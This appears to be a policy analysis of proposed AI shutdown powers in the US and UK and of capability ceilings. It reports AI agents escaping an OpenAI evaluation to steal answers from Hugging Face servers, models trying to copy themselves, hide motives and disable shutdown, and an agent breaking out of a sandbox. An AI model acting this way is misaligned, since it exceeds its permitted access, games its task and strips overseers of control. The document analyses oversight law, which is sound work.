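Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after the OpenAI breach was disclosed, and presented the breach as a reason for it. But the draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, so its incident definitions probably weren't written with this breach in mind. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, and the bill excludes structured testing.

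The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's controlled environment. This is a good argument about red-teaming, but the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still running, so everything the agents did was part of a test. The outcome depends on whether "outside of" testing refers to where the system acts or to what its developer is doing.

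Even without the exclusion, the breach might not count as loss of control. OpenAI's evaluation prompted the models to "pursue advanced exploitation". They were apparently aiming for a good result, as OpenAI intended, but they got it by stealing the answers, which OpenAI did not intend. The government would argue that the theft was a new goal, and OpenAI would respond that it was just a bad way to pursue the original one. The threshold for deaths and damage probably wouldn't settle the matter, because the theft is unlikely to have caused $100 million in damage.

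It makes sense to exclude tests because testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, and companies would have a reason to test less if every time they succeeded counted as an incident. Congress could keep this protection and still cover the July breach by ending the exclusion as soon as a system gains unauthorised access to anything outside the test environment.

A mandatory off switch would not have solved OpenAI's main problem, because its staff apparently could have stopped the evaluation on June 27 and chose not to. The public disclosure came 24 days after the alert that day. A duty to report suspected escapes within a day would have given outsiders a chance to question the decision while it still mattered.

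### What a shutdown can reach

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly sends a model a description of its situation and carries out the model's reply. If the developer stops running the model (a process called inference), the agent gets no more replies and can do nothing new, but any software it has already planted on other computers keeps running.

Stopping inference is one of several options. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare these options to the emergency systems that halt refineries and chemical plants. They explain that people can intervene at many levels, from the hardware to the network, and that at each level somebody different may control the switch. Applied to this bill, their approach gives roughly the following picture:

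| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Disable one ability | Stop running the model | The developer, if it holds the only copies |
| Service | Suspend one account | Cut off every user | The company that offers the service |
| Chips | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect every chip that runs the model | The data centre's operator |
| Data centre | Cut power to some servers | Cut power to the whole site | The data centre's operator |
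| Network | Block one internet address | Cut connections between many addresses | Network operators |

Broader actions do more collateral damage, but some incidents need them. Blocking an account or an address may be enough to stop a criminal misusing a commercial model, but officials may need several broad measures at once if an agent has escaped without its developer's knowledge. Feldgoise and colleagues add that before anyone gives an order, somebody has to find out where the incident is coming from, which switch would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that switch and how to reach them.

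The Secretary's order would go only to the covered entity involved. That works if the model runs on servers the developer controls. If the model has copied itself to machines it rented from someone else, the developer can't switch those machines off, and the bill does not let the Secretary order their owner to do so unless the owner is also a covered entity. Semafor reported that researchers have already caught models trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch.

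Open-weight models pose a bigger problem. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can close its own service, but it can't recall the copies or even find them all. The same is true of stolen weights. A user with a downloaded copy can also remove any shutdown mechanism the developer built into the software.

Taken literally, a duty to be able to shut down an open-weight model would therefore amount to a ban on releasing one. Lieu and Moran leave this problem to the Secretary, who, when updating the definitions, must consider how developers make their weights available. The revenue test may exempt many open-weight models, since a developer earns nothing directly from a free download.

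The bill could still be useful because the most capable models have mostly been closed. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) argues that it is urgent because advanced closed-weight models are already hacking other companies without authorisation. But as open models improve, they gain dangerous capabilities that an order under the bill can't reach.

### The price of ignoring an order

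The German broadcaster DW pointed out that the law would depend on profit-driven companies cooperating. Lieu and Moran therefore added fines of up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and up to $2 million a day for other violations, such as reporting late.

These fines are small for the largest developers. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The maximum fine for ignoring an order would be about 11 percent of a day's revenue, and the fine for a late report would be about 1 percent for each day.

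Now suppose the order covers a model that brings in half of Anthropic's revenue, or about $92 million a day. If the model costs $50 million a day to run, the company loses $42 million a day by obeying and $20 million a day by refusing, so refusing is $22 million a day cheaper. If the model brings in only a quarter of the revenue and costs $25 million a day to run, obeying loses about $21 million a day, and the two choices cost almost the same.

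The penalty would be far harsher for a much smaller company. One that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, and a $20 million fine would be nearly 15 times that.

Companies would also face pressures other than fines. The Secretary could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to enforce the order, and few companies would defy a judge. Customers and investors might also leave a developer that kept a dangerous system running despite the order. In June, Anthropic took its models offline within hours. But a fine is supposed to work when these other pressures don't, and the department could impose one only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Congress could instead set the fine at, say, 150 percent of what the system earned while the company ignored the order, so that the company couldn't profit by refusing.

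### Who decides, and on what grounds?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill switch proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

Under Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether to order a shutdown, after consulting two other officials. The bill only partly specifies what the order would shut off. It lists actions that a company must be able to take, but much depends on rules the Secretary has yet to write. The bill is weakest on when a shutdown is justified, because concealment and loss of control could describe many ordinary faults.

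That vagueness could lead to abuse. A Secretary who disliked a company could search its incident reports for a case of concealment and then order it to withdraw its main product. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and a court could overturn it, but the company might lose weeks of business first. Nonpublic information that companies submit would also be exempt from freedom of information laws, so outsiders might struggle to find out whether the Secretary treated other companies the same way.

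Lieu has replied to the related claim that the government already has enough power. In August he wrote that officials in June had to improvise with a trade law that offered "no defined risk thresholds, no graduated options". He is right that his bill would improve on that, because it would give courts a written definition to apply and the department a range of milder measures to choose from. But the definition would give a company little protection if almost any model met it.

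### Could attackers use the switch?

A way to turn off a system that millions of people use is also a target. A hostile government might try to seize the controls, bribe an employee who has access to them, or forge an order from the Secretary. If it succeeded, it could cut off hospitals, banks and security teams from the system without attacking them directly.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens by imagining a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. It dismisses such scenarios as "good science fiction" that makes for bad policy.

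The security risk is real, but the bill may not increase it much. Any company that hosts a model can already turn it off, and so can an attacker who takes over the company's administrative systems. Under the bill, the Secretary would order the company to act and its staff would carry out the order, so the government would have no remote switch. The company could protect the controls by requiring two people to approve a shutdown, confirming each order through a separate channel, and keeping the controls on a network that the AI system can't reach.

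The risk would grow if the Secretary's rules required every company to install the same mechanism, because one flaw could then affect them all. A well-designed rule would instead specify what a company must be able to do, such as stopping inference within ten minutes, and let each company choose how.

The problem of locked-out operators is an argument for better switches. If the AI system controls the passwords, a switch in its own software is useless, but somebody at the data centre can still disconnect the power. The bill requires companies to be able to shut down a system, but it doesn't require regular drills. It would be stronger if it required companies to arrange a power cut-off with their data centres in advance and to practise it.

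### What happens to the people using it?

Customers pay Anthropic about $185 million a day, and presumably most of them get at least as much value as they pay for. A one-day shutdown of all its models could therefore cost customers more than $100 million, the amount of damage that counts as an incident under the bill. Many could reduce the loss by switching to a rival, but a company that has built its software around one model may need weeks to adapt and test a replacement.

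The bill deals with this only partly. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, but does not have to when issuing an order. The order must be proportionate to the incident, but not explicitly to the damage that the shutdown itself would do. Users would be notified only after the order, when the service might already be gone.

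Reverting to an earlier version of the model would often be the best response, because customers would keep most of the service while engineers worked on the fault. It would help less if the older version had the same fault, or if the incident came from a weakness in the company's security that affected every model it runs. Congress could require companies to keep a tested fallback ready for hospitals, utilities and other critical users, and require the Secretary to weigh the harm of a shutdown before ordering one.

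Bhargava warns that building these controls will be costly, especially for existing systems that lack them. Supporters expect developers to recover some of that cost. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will win customers that their competitors can't. Bhargava reports that companies are already asking AI vendors for kill-switch provisions in their contracts, which suggests some demand for these controls. A customer with such a contract can stop a faulty system without waiting for the Secretary, but the contract protects only that customer.

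## Last-resort shutdown powers proposed in Britain and California

By early June 2026, seven weeks before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, the British MP Alex Sobel had proposed a shutdown power with a different trigger. A minister could use it after judging that an AI system had helped create a catastrophic risk, without waiting for a set number of deaths or amount of damage. In 2024, California's legislature had voted to require developers to build an off switch but let them decide when to use it.

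### What Sobel's clause would have allowed

Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed new clause 12 as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates Britain's rules on protecting the computer systems behind essential services and extends them to large data centres. Eleven MPs sponsored the amendment, including two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and an independent. ControlAI, the campaign group that published *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, worked on the amendment with Sobel.

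The text, in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would let ministers take the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys, in an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- there is a security or operational compromise of at least one relevant computer network
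- an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether it acted alone or a person was using it
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one with a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, a significant weakening of national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. If an AI agent broke into the control system of an electricity network, the minister could therefore act before the power went out.

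Sobel's clause requires a security compromise to have already happened. On June 2, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), he told MPs that the government could act "where there is sufficient evidence that things will go wrong". He named two threats, AI-driven cyberattacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres. His clause deals with the first much better than the second. A dangerous model still in training has usually not compromised anyone's network, and it would not count as "used or deployed", which means made available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services.

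ControlAI notes that the clause could become the first law to define superintelligence. The definition appears only in a list of topics for a report the minister would send to Parliament every six months, so it does not affect the trigger.

The clause also provides only that regulations "may" confer the shutdown power, so a government could accept the clause and never write the regulations. Even if it did write them, the minister could choose not to use the power in an emergency.

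### Drills, notice and the High Court

Any such regulations would have to require data centre operators to have the equipment to carry out an order, maintain a secure channel for receiving it and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, operators would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before resuming operations.

The exercises are probably the most useful part of the clause, and the American bill has no equivalent. Data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running through a power cut, so an operator who has never practised a shutdown may find that cutting the mains supply turns nothing off. A drill would also show how long a shutdown takes and which other customers share the building, which might include a hospital that keeps its records there. But a realistic drill interrupts real services, so operators will prefer to rehearse on paper,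 and the clause does not specify which kind of exercise counts.

The checks on the minister are weaker than the clause's supporters suggested. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate in each House. Sobel told MPs that any operator who received an order would have an immediate right to go to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel it and award compensation. But the clause's duty to give written notice and explain this right expressly covers a separate set of powers, for use against anyone suspected of breaking the rules on preparation, and not the shutdown order itself. An operator could still seek ordinary judicial review.

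The clause also does not expressly make it an offence to ignore a shutdown order, although it does make it an offence to break the rules on preparation. Unlike the American bill, it does not require a shutdown order to be proportionate, so a minister could apparently close a whole data centre when suspending one model would have been enough.

### The Commons debate of June 16

MPs debated the clause four days after the US government forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Sobel argued that attacks on computer systems already do serious damage (Hansard, 2026). A 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which serves the NHS, disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and cost at least £32.7 million. He expected complying with his clause to cost little, because it would apply to a handful of data centres, some of which already had the equipment. He cited as a precedent the Civil Contingencies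 Act 2004, which gives ministers broad powers in emergencies.

Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, argued for deciding in advance. The government had just announced a ban on social media for under-16s, and she thought the difficulty of implementing it showed how hard it is to regulate a technology a decade late. She called it "clearly unacceptable" that Britain had no way to switch off dangerous AI systems.

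The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill already contained a suitable power. It lets the Secretary of State give directions to a regulated organisation if a compromise of its computer systems, or the threat of one, creates a risk to national security. Narayan said these directions could require the organisation to "cease using and isolate an AI model".

This power is broader than Sobel's in that the threat of a compromise is enough and the risk doesn't have to be catastrophic. But it applies only to organisations that the bill regulates. A minister could order an electricity company to disconnect a faulty model, which would help if the company's own use of the model were the problem. The order would do little against a criminal using the same model to attack the company, because the developer could keep serving the criminal. Baroness Kidron later proposed an amendment in the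 House of Lords to find out whether the bill's definition of digital services included large language models and chatbots.

Sobel did not ask for a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs voted on three other amendments that day and rejected each by at least 84 votes. They then passed the bill without a vote.

### The Lords version and the government's refusal

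By August 21, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Kidron, who belongs to no party, had proposed a stronger version in the Lords. Their proposal, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would require companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale, as well as data centre operators, to prepare for a shutdown. Anyone who failed to prepare could go to prison for up to two years. The proposal also covers emergencies caused by any AI system "operating from data centres". The minister could therefore shut down a data centre if an unreleased model housed there compromised a network and created a catastrophic risk.

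The new version adds a paragraph on prison terms without updating the references around it, so the duty to tell operators about the High Court now refers to the prison terms instead. Parliament could easily correct this drafting mistake.

Kidron also proposed that AI services covered by the bill would need the AI Security Institute's approval before anyone could offer them in Britain. There would also have to be evidence that each service could not do certain things, such as evade shutdown, copy itself to an extent that threatens data, or carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. This rule would apply earliest of all, but that evidence is very difficult to produce, since a model that fails to do something in a test may still be able to do it.

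Fadilpašić (2026), in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, reported that supporters called the shutdown power a "vital safety net". On September 4, Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. Within a week, the government had rejected the kill switch. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC, reported the government's reason that blocking dangerous models in Britain would achieve little if the same systems stayed available, or were developed, elsewhere. Peers were considering the bill in Grand Committee, where one objection can stop an amendment, so the clause could not pass there against the government's wishes.

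The government's objection is strong when the attacker and the model are both abroad, because closing a data centre in Slough does nothing to stop a hacker using a model that runs in Virginia. The objection is much weaker if the system causing the damage runs in Britain, or if British hospitals and utilities rely on a model that starts to malfunction. The Secretary of State would be well placed to act in those cases, and it would not matter much that the model was still running elsewhere.

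The objection also leaves Britain dependent on other governments, as the June order showed. In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) reported a related criticism that British companies need to rely less on foreign technology. A shutdown power cannot reduce that reliance, and using it could make matters worse for a company with no British alternative.

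### The government's own clause

On October 19, the government proposed its own amendment. It is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described much broader powers than that purpose might suggest. Ministers would gain wide discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, wherever the companies were based.

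The worldwide reach partly answers the government's objection to a kill switch. Britain can't close a data centre in Virginia, but a company that wants British customers has a reason to let British inspectors examine its model. A company with no business in Britain has much less reason to cooperate.

Inspection and testing would also help the minister establish whether an AI system contributed to a compromise. Sobel's clause requires reasonable grounds for believing this but provides no new way to find out. Inspectors who already knew how a company's models worked and what its logs recorded might establish it in hours. Inspection alone doesn't stop a model, though, so the bill's existing power to direct regulated organisations would still matter once inspectors had found something.

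The government plans to consult the industry and to follow the amendment with secondary legislation, which ministers write under powers granted by an act. Parliament would therefore grant powers now and leave much of the detail until later. This makes it easier to keep up with the technology, but MPs and peers would have to approve the powers without knowing exactly how ministers will use them.

### A judgement or a count?

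These proposals and the American bill would treat the same events differently. The first column below applies the American bill's threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage and leaves out the other kinds of incident the bill covers.

| Event | Count of deaths or dollars | Sobel's clause | Power already in the British bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers find a serious jailbreak, but nobody has used it | No | No, because nothing has been compromised | Possibly, if it threatens a regulated organisation |
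| An AI agent enters an electricity network's controls, and the lights stay on | No | Yes, if large-scale disruption is reasonably likely | Yes, if there is a risk to national security |
| The agent causes a blackout in which 12 people die | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| A chatbot contributes to 12 suicides over a year | Arguably | No, because no network has been compromised | No |

The main advantage of a test based on judgement is that it allows earlier action. In the blackout, the minister could act between the break-in and the first death, while an official with only a numerical threshold would have to wait. But a test based on judgement doesn't always cover more cases. The suicides might meet the numerical threshold, yet they fall outside Sobel's clause because he wrote it for a law about computer networks.

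A numerical threshold is easier to apply than a descriptive one. Sobel did not describe the Synnovis attack as involving AI, but suppose an AI agent had carried it out. The damage of £32.7 million is well under $100 million, so the attack would meet the American threshold only if at least ten people died. It is much harder to decide whether 11,000 disrupted appointments amount to "large-scale disruption" of essential services. Sobel told MPs that his definition followed the high-impact threshold in the national risk register, the government's published assessment of the emergencies Britain might face. But his clause does not mention the register, so a minister would have to rely on the clause's wording alone.

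The standard of proof is also loose, because the minister needs only reasonable grounds to believe in a reasonable likelihood. In an invented example, a minister is 70 percent sure that an AI agent is behind a break-in and thinks that, if so, there is a 20 percent chance of large-scale disruption. The chance that AI will cause a large-scale disruption is then 14 percent. If the minister orders a shutdown whenever the evidence is like this, about six shutdowns in seven will turn out to have been unnecessary. The policy may still be worthwhile if a disruption would do more than about seven times as much harm as a shutdown.

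Another minister might take "likelihood" to mean at least 50 percent. With the same confidence about the cause, this minister would wait until the overall chance reached 35 percent. Both could defend their reading of the clause, so neither companies nor the public the clause is meant to protect could predict when a minister would order a shutdown.

The same looseness makes misuse easier. A company can hardly prove that nobody would have died, even when it can show that nobody did. British judges also tend to defer to ministers on national security, where much of the evidence is secret. A minister who wanted to punish a company would still need a compromised network and some evidence linking the break-in to AI, which is more than the US Commerce Department disclosed in June. But small break-ins are common, and the minister would only have to argue that one might become a catastrophe.

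Parliament could combine the two kinds of trigger. Below a stated number of deaths or amount of damage, the minister could act on a judgement about the risk. Above it, the minister would have to order a shutdown or explain to Parliament within a day why not. Officials could then act early on good evidence and would find it harder to do nothing after a disaster.

### California's off switch

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. The requirement did not cover copies controlled by others, so it would not have prevented developers from publishing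 a model's weights.

Large computing providers would have had a similar duty. They would have needed the ability to cut off computing resources to any customer that bought enough to train a covered model. The state could therefore have relied on either the developer or the data centre to carry out a shutdown.

California's SB 1047 would not have let a state official order a developer to shut down a model. Each developer would have written a safety protocol describing when it would do so, and would therefore have set the conditions itself. The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law and asked a court for an injunction. A judge could have acted on evidence of an imminent threat to public safety, but only after the state brought a case.

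Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly to the models it covered, not to the off switch. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks while a small one that made critical decisions would face none. He added that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

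Sobel's clause avoids this objection because it has no size threshold. It would cover a small model that took down the electricity grid but not a huge one that answered homework questions. Its trigger is much vaguer, though, because developers can't measure catastrophic risk the way they can count the operations they used.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, which led to the 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. That September he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations that he had criticised a year earlier but imposes much lighter duties. Developers must report serious incidents, and the largest must also publish safety frameworks and follow them. The law does not require any developer to be able to shut a model down. This suggests that Newsom cared at least as much about what the law required of developers as about which models it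 covered.

### Would the facts arrive in time?

A government must learn of an incident before it can use a shutdown power in response. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a general deadline of 72 hours. The British bill requires an initial notification within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, an MP told the Commons in June.

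OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which the company disclosed 24 days after its first alert, gives some idea of the difference. If each deadline had run from that alert on June 27, the latest reporting dates would have been:

| Rule | Latest report |
|---|---|
| British bill, initial notification | June 28 |
| California, imminent danger to life | June 28 |
| British bill, fuller report | June 30 |
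| New York | June 30 |
| California, other incidents | July 12 |

All of these dates fall before the public disclosure. But a deadline starts only once a company recognises an incident that the law covers, and OpenAI's staff had decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. Most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident require someone to be hurt, so the breach might never have counted as one.

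Even a prompt report may come too late. If the harm becomes irreversible on day five, and it takes four days to establish the facts and shut the system down, the report has to arrive within a day. New York's 72-hour deadline would bring the total to seven days, and California's 15-day deadline would bring it to 19. If an agent can copy itself to other machines within hours, none of these deadlines is short enough, and officials would need direct access to the company's alerts.

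The report also has to reach somebody who can interpret it. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) includes a modest proposal, amendment 6. Within 72 hours of receiving a report of an incident that materially involved machine learning, Britain's cyber incident team would have had to send the technical details to the AI Security Institute. The institute's researchers test frontier models, so they are better placed than most officials to tell an AI agent's attack from an ordinary one. MPs did not vote on this amendment either. If the team received a report on the third day and took the full 72 hours, the institute would not see the details until the sixth.

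Illinois will require independent audits of large frontier developers every year from 2028. Auditors could make the other reports more reliable by checking whether a company's monitoring tools would notice an escape, whether staff pass alerts on, and whether earlier incidents went unreported. A minister who had to judge a risk in a few hours would then know better how far to trust the company's account. But an annual audit can't warn anyone about an emergency, and developers may replace their main models two or three times between audits.

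American states that receive incident reports have not given themselves emergency powers to act on them. California's Office of Emergency Services can collect reports under SB 53, but the law does not authorise it to suspend a model. If a developer reported a dangerous escape within an hour, the office could alert the federal government, which still has no shutdown law.

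## Ceilings on AI capability that hold until safeguards are shown

Under the shutdown powers proposed in Washington and London, an AI system keeps running until an official decides to stop it. A ceiling on capability instead requires developers to stop at a limit set in advance until someone has shown that a stated condition holds, usually that adequate safeguards exist. Development remains paused if the tests are late, the evidence is unclear or the officials disagree.

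American law requires a drug company to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but officials generally have to show that a dietary supplement is unsafe before they can remove it from sale. Most if-then commitments resemble the rule for supplements, because development continues until a test shows danger.

A ceiling deals with the decision-speed gap by making a slow institution delay the danger instead of the response. A developer waiting below a ceiling loses from every week of delay, so it has a reason to pay for good tests and hand over the results, whereas a developer that may continue until someone proves its model dangerous gains from every week the proof takes.

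Such a ceiling also delays many safe models. Suppose again that 2 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test for danger catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. Suppose also that a second rule requires proof of safety. Because proof is hard to produce, only 60 percent of the safe models can supply it, and 1 percent of the dangerous ones get through by mistake.

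| Rule | Dangerous models that go ahead | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unless a test shows danger | 0.2 | 4.9 |
| Stop until evidence shows safety | 0.02 | 39.2 |

With these invented numbers, the stricter rule holds back about 190 more safe models for each additional dangerous one it stops. That could be justified to avoid losing control of AI altogether, but it would be excessive for preventing credit card fraud. This helps explain why the main proposals for ceilings are about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across most mental work.

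### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and unveiled the bill on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press).

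*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers any system that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

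The first definition may already apply to existing products, because it doesn't specify which humans a system has to match. Today's best models probably match an average adult over a broad range of written work, but they probably don't match the leading expert in every field. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the ban. Two officials with the same test results could easily disagree about whether Astra was legal. The Associated Press described the ban as covering systems that exceed human ability, which is a higher bar than matching it.

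The second definition is closer to what worries the sponsors, but nobody can test it directly. Officials would have to test component skills, such as hacking, persuasion and evading shutdown, and then decide how many of them add up to an ability to disempower humanity. The definition also covers "undermining" a government, which is much easier than overthrowing one, so a model that writes effective disinformation might qualify.

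A new cabinet-level department would apply these definitions, with advice from a board of outside experts. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary lists subverting shutdown commands among the capabilities to remove. But *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes systems with that ability among those the bill would ban outright. A developer could repair such a model under the first description but would have to give it up under the second.

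The pause on advanced AI would end when the new regulator was "up and running" and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. This condition is fairly easy to check, but it concerns the regulator, not the technology. A president could end the pause early by appointing a secretary who issued minimal rules in the first month, or prolong it for years without asking Congress by leaving posts empty. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in 2002, but it mostly merged existing agencies. A department that had to hire scarce specialists and write its rules from scratch would need much longer.

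Other proposals would have different people decide when to resume. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to pause construction of new data centres. According to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, Sanders's version would last until Congress enacted further laws. A draft from the Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) quotes a statement by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, calling for a ban on superintelligence "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely. That condition does concern the technology, but somebody would have to decide when scientists had reached a consensus, and a few determined dissenters on either side could dispute that indefinitely.

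Under the Sanders–Casar bill, people could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. A company could treat the fines in the AI Kill Switch Act as a cost of doing business, but not these penalties. But prosecutors may hesitate to dissolve a company whose products much of the economy depends on, and American courts strike down criminal laws that don't give people fair notice of what they forbid. The bill's definition may or may not cover Astra, which would give defendants an obvious ground for challenging it.

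Sanders's office presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their promises. It quotes Meta's earlier statement that it would "stop development" and OpenAI's that it would "halt further development" if their technology became too dangerous for the available safeguards, along with Anthropic's promise to pause. Some of the companies' own staff agree with Sanders, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who supported the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

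The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, two other representatives introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents. Those guidelines would be voluntary, as Common Dreams noted.

### OpenAI's rising limits

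In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". All the leading laboratories would adopt the limits. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, but passing each one would require a demonstration that sufficient safeguards were in place.

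Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say what that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

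These gaps matter more for a ceiling than for most rules, because the reversed default works only if somebody can refuse permission to continue. If each laboratory judges its own safeguards, one that wants to continue will convince itself that they are sufficient and do so. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits".

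In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models because an AI agent had broken out of a sandbox. Constantin reports that the company says this had "a real competitive cost". A company that has stopped once might do so again. But OpenAI chose when to pause and for how long, whereas a shared ceiling would sometimes require it to stop when it saw no need.

The proposals differ most in what would allow work to resume:

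| Proposal | What stops | What allows it to resume | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence | Only a change in the law | Congress |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Advanced AI development | A working regulator with rules and reviews | The new department |
| Data centre moratorium | Building new data centres | Further laws | Congress |
| Hinton and Bengio's statement | Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety | Nobody named |
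| OpenAI's limits | Progress past each limit | Proof of sufficient safeguards | Not settled |

### What perplexity measures

A limit on how smart AI may become needs a unit of measurement. Eight days before Altman and Brockman's essay, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

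Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. To calculate its perplexity, take the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, find their geometric mean, and divide 1 by the result. For *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

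Suppose the model gave the three words that appeared probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 0.25, and 1 divided by 0.25 gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, for a perplexity of about 2.5. Because better models have lower perplexity, a ceiling on capability means a minimum perplexity.

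Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual for loss, perplexity falls from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.0 at a loss of 0.70.

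The measure has three advantages as the basis for a ceiling. It is a single number that developers already track during training, so they could stop a training run as it approached the limit. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has also remained useful while models outgrew many other tests. And it captures improvements in training methods, which a count of operations misses, as a member of METR's staff, speaking personally, noted in a reaction that Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

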